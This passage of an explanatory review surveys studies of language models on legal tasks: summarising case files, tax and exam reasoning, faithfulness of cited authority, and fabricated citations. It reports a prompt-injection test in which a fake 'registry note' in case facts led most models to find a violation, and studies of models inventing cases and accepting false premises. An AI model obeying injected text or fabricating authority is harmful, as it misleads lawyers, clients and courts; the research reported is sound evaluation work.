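These scores are probably too low. When models and people extracted the 26 items from the same summary, the best model, GPT-5, agreed with the people at only 72.2% on the same scale, so a faultless summary might score well below 100%. The comparison between items is more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three items about settlements. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases, so those last three scores rest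 on very few examples, but all the top models were weak on these items.

Dou and colleagues point out that settlements are mentioned rarely and usually near the end of a case file, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 10% lower on the longest files than on the shortest, even though the longest fitted within its length limit. For the longest files, the experts wrote summaries of about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

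The models could find information that their summaries had left out. When Dou and colleagues gave a model the documents in pieces and had it update a list of the 26 items as it went, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries. This method also produced more false entries, because early mistakes stayed in the list.

TriBench-Ko shows that models are also bad at noticing omissions. It tested whether 13 models could tell if a ready-made summary of a judgment was accurate. On average, they were right 86% of the time when the possible error was an invention, but only 60% when it was an omission, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 58%. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, also did far better on inventions than on omissions across the benchmark's four tasks. The models had to answer yes or no, which left them little room to work through a long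 judgment, and most of the 13 were small. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model asked whether anything is missing will notice an omission.

Models now invent basic facts much less often. *Multi-LexSum* (2022) tested an early model on lawsuits from the same Clearinghouse. The model tended to invent key details such as the filing date or the name of the court, and the Clearinghouse's writers said that correcting a draft would take longer than writing the summary from scratch. Four years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the filing date right more reliably than any other item.

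### Does supplying the text reduce invention?

If a lawyer types only the name of a case and asks for a summary, a chatbot that does not search the web has no judgment to read. It must answer closed-book, though the result will look much like a summary of a judgment it was given.

Closed-book answers about case law are often false. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, 66.9% of the models' references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to statutes were wrong, across answers written with and without the text of the law. GPT-4's error rate in the older study of US federal cases was similar, at 58%.

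Summaries of supplied text are much more accurate, though still imperfect. Liu and colleagues used four automatic checkers to assess summaries of EU legislation, with only the source document as evidence. The average scores, which are roughly the share of claims the source supports, were 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, 78% to 79% for the other four models, and 85% for the official summaries. It is unlikely that 15% of the claims in the official summaries are false, so much of their shortfall must come from the checkers or from background information that the writers added. The five-to-seven-point gap between the models and the official summaries is probably a better guide to the models' extra errors than their full shortfall of about 20%.

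None of these studies tested the same model on the same cases with and without the text, and the counts are of references in one, questions in another and claims in a third, so subtracting one rate from another would be meaningless. The difference is still large enough to justify always supplying the judgment. This also makes an unsupported claim easier to catch, because the lawyer can compare it with a document that is already open.

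## Applying legal rules to facts

A contract clause may allow termination for "repeated delay", but neither its wording nor a summary of a similar case settles whether three late deliveries are enough. Someone has to compare the facts with the conditions of the rule and reach a conclusion. Lawyers can disagree about that conclusion, which makes a model's answer hard to grade. Researchers have therefore often tested models on tax questions, where applying the rule to the facts gives a number.

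### One tax question, step by step

The best-known set of such questions is SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), on which GPT-3.5 improved slightly after its BLT training. SARA contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short invented cases, according to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) explains that SARA's makers edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous. The sections are therefore tidier than real law. In 100 of the cases, the question is how much tax somebody owes.

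In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and Bob earned nothing. They married on 3 February 2017 and filed separate tax returns. Alice's correct tax is $6,621, which takes four steps to calculate.

1. Find the provisions. Section 1 sets the rates, with a different table for each filing status. Section 7703 defines who counts as married, section 63 gives the standard deduction, and section 151 gives the personal exemptions.
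2. Read their conditions. Section 7703 looks at the last day of the year. Section 151 allows an extra exemption for a spouse who has no income and is nobody's dependent, if the couple does not file jointly.
3. Match the facts. Alice was married on 31 December, so the table for married people filing separately applies. Bob had no income, so Alice gets two exemptions.
4. Compute. Taxable income is $39,212 − $3,000 − (2 × $2,000) = $32,212. The tax is $2,767.50 plus 28% of the amount above $18,450, which comes to $6,620.86.

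(These are the dollar amounts printed in the statute, without the yearly adjustments for inflation, so they are no use for a real return.)

A model can slip at any step. The table shows what three plausible mistakes would do to the answer.

| Mistake | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Treats Alice as unmarried | $6,706 | +1.3% |
| Overlooks the exemption for Bob | $7,181 | +8.5% |
| Uses the rates and deduction for a joint return | $4,382 | −34% |

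The usual scoring rule for these cases accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one, so two of the three mistakes would count as correct, including the one that gets Alice's marital status wrong.

### SARA scores from GPT-3 to 2026

Early models could hardly apply legal rules to facts. BERT, a language model from 2018, did only slightly better on SARA than always giving the more common answer, according to *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024). In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues left the 100 tax-amount cases out of their test of GPT-3 because the model handled large numbers badly.

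In the latest study, *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models the statute and 91 tax-amount cases and asked only for a dollar figure.

| Model | Within 10% of the correct tax | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 4.4% |

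Four of the models are now good at applying legal rules to facts. Some of the three-to-nine-point gap between the columns probably comes from legal mistakes like the ones above, so the stricter column is the better guide for a lawyer.

The results in the bottom two rows look surprisingly poor, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are capable models. They gave plausible but wrong amounts, probably because they answered immediately without working through the arithmetic, while the other four models reason step by step before answering by default. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for "just the figure" may get a wrong amount for the same reason.

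### Bar exams and law-school exams

*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) recounts that OpenAI put GPT-4's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam in most US states, at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez disputed that percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2025). It came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of July candidates overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Among only those who passed, its essay score was at about the 15th percentile.

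Law professors at the University of Maryland, including Blair-Stanek, have since given models their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from B+ to D. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 received three A+s, one A, one A−, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). The professors repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better than o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* Because an A+ leaves little room for improvement, this result is weak evidence about whether the models have stopped improving.

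Models do less well when people mark their long written answers against strong human scripts. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human candidates on four Indian multiple-choice exams. On a written paper on practice and procedure, all five graders gave it a lower mark than the human script, with an average of 68.4 against 81.6. The graders' marks for the human script ranged from 69 to 98, so a single grade is an imprecise measure of such work.

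### LEXam

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The questions are in German and English and cover Swiss, European and international law. For the 2,541 open questions used for testing, three models marked each answer against the professor's, and the lowest mark counted.

GPT-5 scored highest of 35 models, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.8, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4, slightly below the much older GPT-4o. Models did worse on Swiss law than on international law.

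Fan and colleagues checked the automatic marking against three legal experts on 50 answers. On 34 to 37 of them, the automatic mark was closer to the average of two experts' marks than the third expert's mark was. The experts differed from each other by almost two points out of ten, so the automatic marking is about as good as one can expect, but not very precise. The university could not release its students' marks, so we don't know what grade a score of 70.2 would have earned.

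Each multiple-choice question lists several statements and asks which combination is right. With 16 combinations, GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52.4%, while guessing would score about 6%. Fan and colleagues also varied only the number of combinations offered for 385 questions with five statements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four combinations, 45.2% with 16 and 35.6% with 32.

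Every version of the question tests the same law. Five statements can be true or false in 32 ways, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five and can't rely on elimination. If it judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 35% of the time. A score of 35.6% is therefore compatible with judging most individual statements correctly, while 68.6% overstates the model's ability.

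### Expert grading of Japanese bar essays

In the writing test of the Japanese bar exam, candidates read a long story and answer questions such as whether a trader must pay 500,000 yen for a consignment of matsutake mushrooms. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question three times, once from the question alone, once with sample answers, and once with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven legal experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers.

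The average mark was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, anything below 25 is an automatic fail. The experts rated no answer excellent, 10 good, 17 adequate and 162 poor.

A law graduate then checked every reference to a law or precedent. The error rates given earlier, 14.8% for laws (381 of 2,575 references) and 66.9% for precedents (295 of 441), come from this check. The table shows the average marks and the combined share of false references for each prompt.

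| Model | Mark: question only | Mark: with samples | Mark: with samples and statutes | False references: question only | False references: with samples | False references: with samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

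The pooled error rates mostly reflect o3, which produced 539 of the 676 false references. About 30% of its references were false, compared with 11% or 12% for each of the other models. It also cited far more references. When given only the question, it cited 32 per answer, while GPT-4o cited five.

Supplying the statutes helped Claude 3 Opus a good deal and the other two models very little. The experts' comments suggest the benefit was limited because the statutes mainly corrected the models' citations. The experts complained of missing or wrong laws in 11 of the 32 answers they commented on without the statutes, and in 6 of 36 with them. Their complaints about weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed, at 10 of 32 without the statutes and 10 of 36 with them.

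o3, which earned A+s in Maryland, averaged about 30 out of 100 in the Japanese study. The Maryland professors had set it to reason at length, while the Japanese study used the default setting. The language, legal system and marking scales also differed, and it's impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most. One marker per subject is also a weak basis for a score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), trained examiners of Thai bar essays split between two coherent readings of the marking rules wherever the rules were silent. The Japanese researchers warn against comparing the models' marks with those of real candidates, and all three models have since been superseded.

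### Does the written reasoning show what decided the answer?

A reply that quotes clause 14.2 and then concludes that the client may terminate appears to base its conclusion on that clause. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether this is so in seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

In their counterfactual method, the researchers keep the facts the same, change the law, and check whether the model's answer changes. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The researchers ask the model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and require it to name the authority it relies on. They then ask whether the same facts violate Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. They do the same with the subject areas of US Supreme Court cases and with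 two types of clause in confidentiality agreements.

The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often, in 30% to 77% of the human-rights and Supreme Court cases and 43% to 50% of the contracts.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the facts may violate neither article. A fairer test uses only cases where the two correct answers differ, so that a model must change its verdict to be right both times. In these cases, the models changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of the human-rights cases, 33% to 67% of the Supreme Court cases and 50% to 67% of the contracts (with only 10 to 12 contracts per model). Rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of the human-rights verdicts, so some of the changes are probably noise.

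Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case in CaseHOLD questions with "Doe v. Roe". This changed the chosen holding at most 22% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because a good lawyer could also pick the right holding from the surrounding text without knowing the name.

Sadhu and colleagues also read a provisional verdict from each model's internal state at the end of each sentence. The models always named the authority before this verdict settled, and often never mentioned it again. The researchers suspect that the models name the authority as a formality and then decide based on the facts, but accept that their design can't prove this.

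A second experiment is relevant to anyone who pastes an opponent's documents into a model. The researchers added a fake "registry note" to the facts, telling the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73% to 96% of cases. In many of those cases they would have found a violation without the note, which changed 19% to 41% of verdicts.

The audit also compares its models with older classifiers that researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of legal examples. On the human-rights cases, Qwen3-8B scored 88.9% with no legal training and the fine-tuned Legal-BERT scored 64.0, but Sadhu and colleagues say the two figures measure different things. Qwen3-8B answered yes or no about one article, in 30 cases chosen to be half yes and half no. Legal-BERT had to identify which of many articles the court had found violated, and its score was an F1 averaged over the articles.

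CaseHOLD allows a fairer comparison because both kinds of model choose among five holdings. Qwen3-8B scored 83.3%, compared with 75.4% for the best classifier, but its score counts only the 24 of 30 cases in which it gave a usable answer. It got 20 right, so it scored 67% if the other six count as wrong.

Stronger models can pass this kind of test. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger has suffered $750,000 of harm in a car accident. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, and the judge must decide which law applies. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which the experiment took to be the state where the driver and passenger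 both lived.

The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and how sympathetic each party seemed, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Changing either the court or the place of the accident reverses the right answer, so GPT-5 can't have been reciting the rule without applying it.

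Other models scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90% and o4-mini at 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the shared home state, whichever rule applied.

It would be unfair to conclude that half of the judges' decisions were wrong, because Posner and Saran think the South Dakota test leaves room for discretion. The judges tended to avoid the cap, perhaps because it seemed unjust to a badly injured woman. The experiment shows that the best models apply a stated rule reliably, but not whether judges should do only that.

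### Ordinary meaning and the wording of the question

When a dispute is over the meaning of a single word, US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand it, and some have asked a chatbot. Judge Kevin Newsom did so for "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He argued that models were trained on so much everyday language that they can predict how people use a word. Judge Joshua Deahl asked a chatbot whether leaving a dog in a hot car for over an hour is harmful, according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026).

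Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that argument on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories" and an accident damages the GPS device in the car. About 30 native speakers had already judged each dispute. The researchers gave each dispute to 15 models, mostly small open ones plus GPT-4, using nine wordings of the same question. Some wordings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the loss was covered.

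The models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. This test is somewhat harsh, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, which would confuse many people. But when Purushothama and colleagues removed the four most disruptive wordings, the answers to the other five still agreed in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes.

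GPT-4 was also the closest to human opinion. With the plain yes-or-no question and a cut-off chosen using the human answers, it matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Three of the models each gave the same answer, either "covered" or "not covered", to all 138 disputes.

The results show that one reply to one wording is poor evidence of what a word means, and that a party who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until a model gives it. They don't show how a current chatbot would do, because none of the models is recent and all had to answer in a single word, without reasoning.

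A model can give different answers to an identical question. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win invented disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions. By contrast, GPT-5's choice-of-law answers stayed the same when Posner and Saran changed the prompt. Wording probably matters most on close questions, which are the ones lawyers most want help with.

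### What exam success says about practice

Applying rules to facts seems close to a solved problem for the best models when the facts are settled and they are given the law. Models have gone from failing SARA to scoring over 90% on its hardest questions, from a D to an A+ in law school, and to a perfect score on a case that divided federal judges. The Japanese essays are the main result against this conclusion.

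*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* objects that exams leave out the hard part, because somebody with legal training has already put the facts of every benchmark question in order and cut the irrelevant ones. When its experiment added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to 100 LEXam questions, accuracy generally fell. This is weak evidence because it covers only three small OpenAI models. The argument is also mainly about people without a lawyer, and the paper accepts that benchmark scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer writes the prompt.

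Sadowski and Chudziak provide better evidence because they altered the facts of the same tax cases their models had solved. When they deleted a figure needed for the calculation, such as Alice's income, the models almost never gave the original answer. The models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of these cases, depending on the model, and otherwise returned an unsupported number or $0.

The models did worse when the facts contradicted each other. When the facts stated both that Alice and Bob file jointly and that they file separately, GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 without mentioning the conflict. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four accurate models gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. But when asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

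The models also reported missing facts in 80% of the undamaged cases, with some justification. SARA does not specify whether Alice or Bob is blind or over 65, or whether Bob itemised deductions, which would have reduced Alice's standard deduction to zero. Exam candidates can assume that an unmentioned fact is absent, but a client may have left out a fact only because nobody asked about it.

When the lawyer with the supply contract asks "may my client terminate after three late deliveries?", the lawyer has already chosen the facts and named the issue, as the writer of an exam question does. If the client emailed the supplier that the second delay was no problem, the model can't take that into account unless the lawyer has found the email and put it in the prompt.

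## Citing legal authority from memory

If the chatbot did not search the web, all the information about the court case in its reply on the supply contract came from the model's training. The best models now apply a stated rule to settled facts very well. Recalling which court held what, and where the decision is printed, is a separate ability, and the results for case law are much worse.

### Why a model invents a citation

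Citations have a regular form: two parties joined by "v.", a volume number, an abbreviation, a page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many of them can produce a well-formed one every time. Some of the content is also predictable, since volume numbers rise over the years and "F. Supp." goes with the federal trial courts. But a model can't infer from a dispute between Lipman and Massachusetts that the case is at page 593 of volume 311. That location is arbitrary, so the model has to have retained it from training to cite the case reliably.

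*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) helps explain errors about facts of this kind. It proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Spelling has patterns, so models can easily tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspell. The birthday of a person who never appears in the training text has no pattern, so a model can only guess whether a stated birthday is true. It would be wrong half the time, which means that nearly all the birthdays it produces for such people would be false.

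A related result ties errors to how often a fact appears in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training. By the same logic, a model should be fairly reliable on a landmark decision that thousands of later opinions cite, but not on a trial court ruling that only two cite. These bounds apply to a model that has learned to imitate its training text, and not, for example, to one that always answers "I don't know" and so never invents a case.

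Models seldom answer that way, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who tune their models to such tests reward guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and declining would score higher. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

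### Five kinds of wrong citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts the errors in real court filings into five kinds.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a filing in Nevada | There is no such case. |
| Wrong name | "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" | The case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
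| Wrong pincite | "830 F.3d at 511" | The passage is on page 514. |
| Misquotation | *Chambers v. NASCO*, quoted on "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" | The decision does not contain these words. |
| Misstated holding | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited as requiring a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement | The decision does not deal with that point. |

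(The researchers made the pincite error themselves, by changing a correct page number.)

Looking up the citation reveals the first two errors, but finding the other three requires reading the decision. Those three are not rare. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

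A citation can be accurate in all five respects and still mislead. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit, so an answer that cites it relies on a real rule about the right subject. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so someone who trusted the answer might give up on day 40, when they could still appeal.

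Taranukhin and Shwartz would call this a hallucination. They consider a legal claim sound only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the jurisdiction and the facts, is still in force, and has the status the answer gives it. A dissent presented as the court's holding would fail the last condition. These conditions fairly describe what lawyers need, but checking them takes a lot of work because someone with legal training has to examine every claim. The researchers have tried their labels only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves. None of the hallucination rates below uses a standard this strict.

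### Federal cases in 2024

The much-quoted 58% hallucination rate comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and asked four models up to 14 kinds of question about them, for more than 800,000 queries in all. For nine kinds of question, they checked the answers against existing records. For the other five, such as the central holding, they asked the model twice and counted a hallucination when the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses mistakes that the model repeated in both answers, so those rates are minimums.

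On the nine kinds of question with checkable answers, the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
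| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Name a case that it cites | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The first row shows the difference between using a pattern and recalling an arbitrary fact. The prompt included each case's citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the U.S. Reports, so a citation to that series identifies the court. The series for the courts of appeals covers 13 courts and the one for the district courts covers 94, and GPT-4's errors rose with the number of possible courts.

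Among Supreme Court cases, errors dropped steeply for roughly the most prominent tenth and were most common for the oldest and newest. The theory of rare facts broadly predicts this pattern. An exception appeared among the 13 federal courts of appeals, where the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

Dahl and colleagues found that including worked examples in the prompt made little difference overall, but quotation was an exception. When they asked GPT-4 to quote a court of appeals decision, 0.1% of its answers were false without examples and 64% were false with three. They counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so GPT-4 probably declined to quote in most cases until the examples indicated that a quotation was expected. A lawyer who pastes a model brief full of citations into a chatbot and asks for another like it may have the same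 effect.

The models also accepted false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions it has never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of the false Supreme Court dissents, 84% of those in the courts of appeals and 53% of the false overrulings. Google's PaLM 2 did so at least 98% of the time. Llama 2 almost never did, but it was hardly more reliable, since it often replied that the real case or judge did not exist.

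Lawyers often ask questions with hidden premises. A lawyer who asks "Which case allows a buyer to terminate after three late deliveries?" assumes that there is one. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models. The closest result is from Sadowski and Chudziak's tax experiment, in which models from 2025 and 2026 usually answered cases with contradictory facts as if nothing were wrong.

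### Citations in drafts: eight ChatGPT models

Dahl's questions are a little artificial, because few lawyers ask a chatbot who wrote an opinion. Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested something closer to practice. They collected court filings in which AI had fabricated citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. One prompt contains a woman's arguments against a ruling that refused her a waiver of court fees, with instructions to write an objection and cite relevant cases.

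The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and the commercial service Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. That increase is too large to attribute to chance.

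The count includes only non-existent cases and wrong names, and leaves out false quotations and misstated holdings. But the prompts imitate filings in which AI had already made errors, so they may be harder than ordinary drafting work.

Citing more obscure cases can't by itself explain the rise in errors. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, while newer models cite less famous cases and put more citations in each document. But the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, and made the fewest errors. The experiment does not identify another reason for the rise.

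A document with many citations can be likely to contain a false one even when the error rate per citation is low. If each citation independently has a probability *p* of being false, the probability of at least one false citation among 30 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30.

| Rate per citation | False citations expected in 30 | Chance of at least one in 30 | Citations needed for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
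| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 0.4 | 31% | 56 |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 2.0 | 87% | 10 |

For a 30-citation brief to have less than a 1% chance of containing a false citation, the error rate would have to be below about one in 3,000 citations. That assumes errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because a subject with little case law is likely to produce several at once. The average number of false citations per brief would then stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer briefs.

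### Statutes from memory: the Thai test

Some models now do better than one in 3,000, at least for statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts. One part of the test was closed-book, and the researchers checked every section a model cited against a database of 106,041 sections of Thai law.

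| Model | Sections cited | Sections that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited. Several models with downloadable weights did far worse, including three of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which invented between 38% and 53%. Across all 33 models, about four in five invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

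These figures look impossible to reconcile with 6.57% for GPT-5.1, but the two tests differ in at least four ways.

The Thai models are newer. The leading ones came out in 2026, while GPT-5.1 dates from 2025.

Statutes are also easier for models to remember than cases. Courts apply the same code sections over and over, so the training text repeats them, while it rarely mentions most decisions. In the Japanese bar exam study, models got precedents wrong far more often than statutes.

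The Thai check is also more forgiving because it passes any citation to a section that exists, even if the model cites section 420 of a long code when it should have cited section 425. A case citation has to match a name to a volume and a page, so almost any error can be detected. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also left out citations that they could not confirm or rule out with their database, such as those to some ministerial regulations.

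Finally, the Thai questions always had a right section to cite, because they come from cases that a court decided under particular sections. The Princeton prompts, however, instructed the model to cite cases supporting one side's arguments, whether or not good ones existed.

No experiment separates these causes. The Thai study shows that models can cite a real section that is still the wrong one. Working from memory, most of the commercial models scored an F1 of only 0.26 to 0.60 when their citations were compared with the sections the court relied on. Some of that shortfall is harmless, because good models tend to cite related sections that the court did not mention. The leading models can still clearly recall a lot of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's marking scale from memory and 7.78 with a search tool. Three other models marked the answers.

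Nobody appears to have run the Princeton prompts on the leading models of late 2026. The best recent evidence about cases comes from *Commit or Abstain?*, which used CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test on the holdings of US cases. In one experiment, models were given only a case's citation and had to pick its holding from five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 74% of 406 questions right, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 50% and GPT-4o-mini got 35%, while guessing would get 20%. So even cheap models have memorized a good deal of case law. But the best of them still missed a quarter of the holdings when the right answer was among the options, and a model drafting a brief has to produce the holding without any options.

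### When none of the holdings is right

In ordinary CaseHOLD, one of the five holdings is always correct, so guessing can only help a model's score. A lawyer looking for authority can't assume that a correct answer is among the options. The main experiment in *Commit or Abstain?* tests what models do when it is absent.

Each CaseHOLD question is a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, with the bracketed statement of that case's holding blanked out. The model has to choose the missing holding from five options. The new version adds a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions (31%), chosen at random, a similarly worded holding from another case replaces the correct one, so the sixth option becomes the right answer.

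The test compares six ordinary generative models with four "decision models". A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Right on ordinary CaseHOLD | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
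| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
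| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |

When no holding was right, the generative models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev did so least often, at 30%, but it also rejected every holding in 26% of the questions that had a correct one.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. On the new version of the test, d1-ultra scored 73.6% and pplx-decider 73.1%, but pplx-decider was much more likely to choose a holding when it should have chosen none.

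The six generative models are mostly small and cheap, ran on low reasoning settings, and had to reply with a single letter. A leading model with time to reason might do much better. The test supplies the passage and the candidate holdings, so it isn't closed-book. It isolates one step of the process, the choice between offering an authority and answering that there is none. No lawyers took the test, so there is no human rate for comparison.

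### Can the model tell when it is unsure?

A wrong citation would do less harm if it came with a warning. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are.

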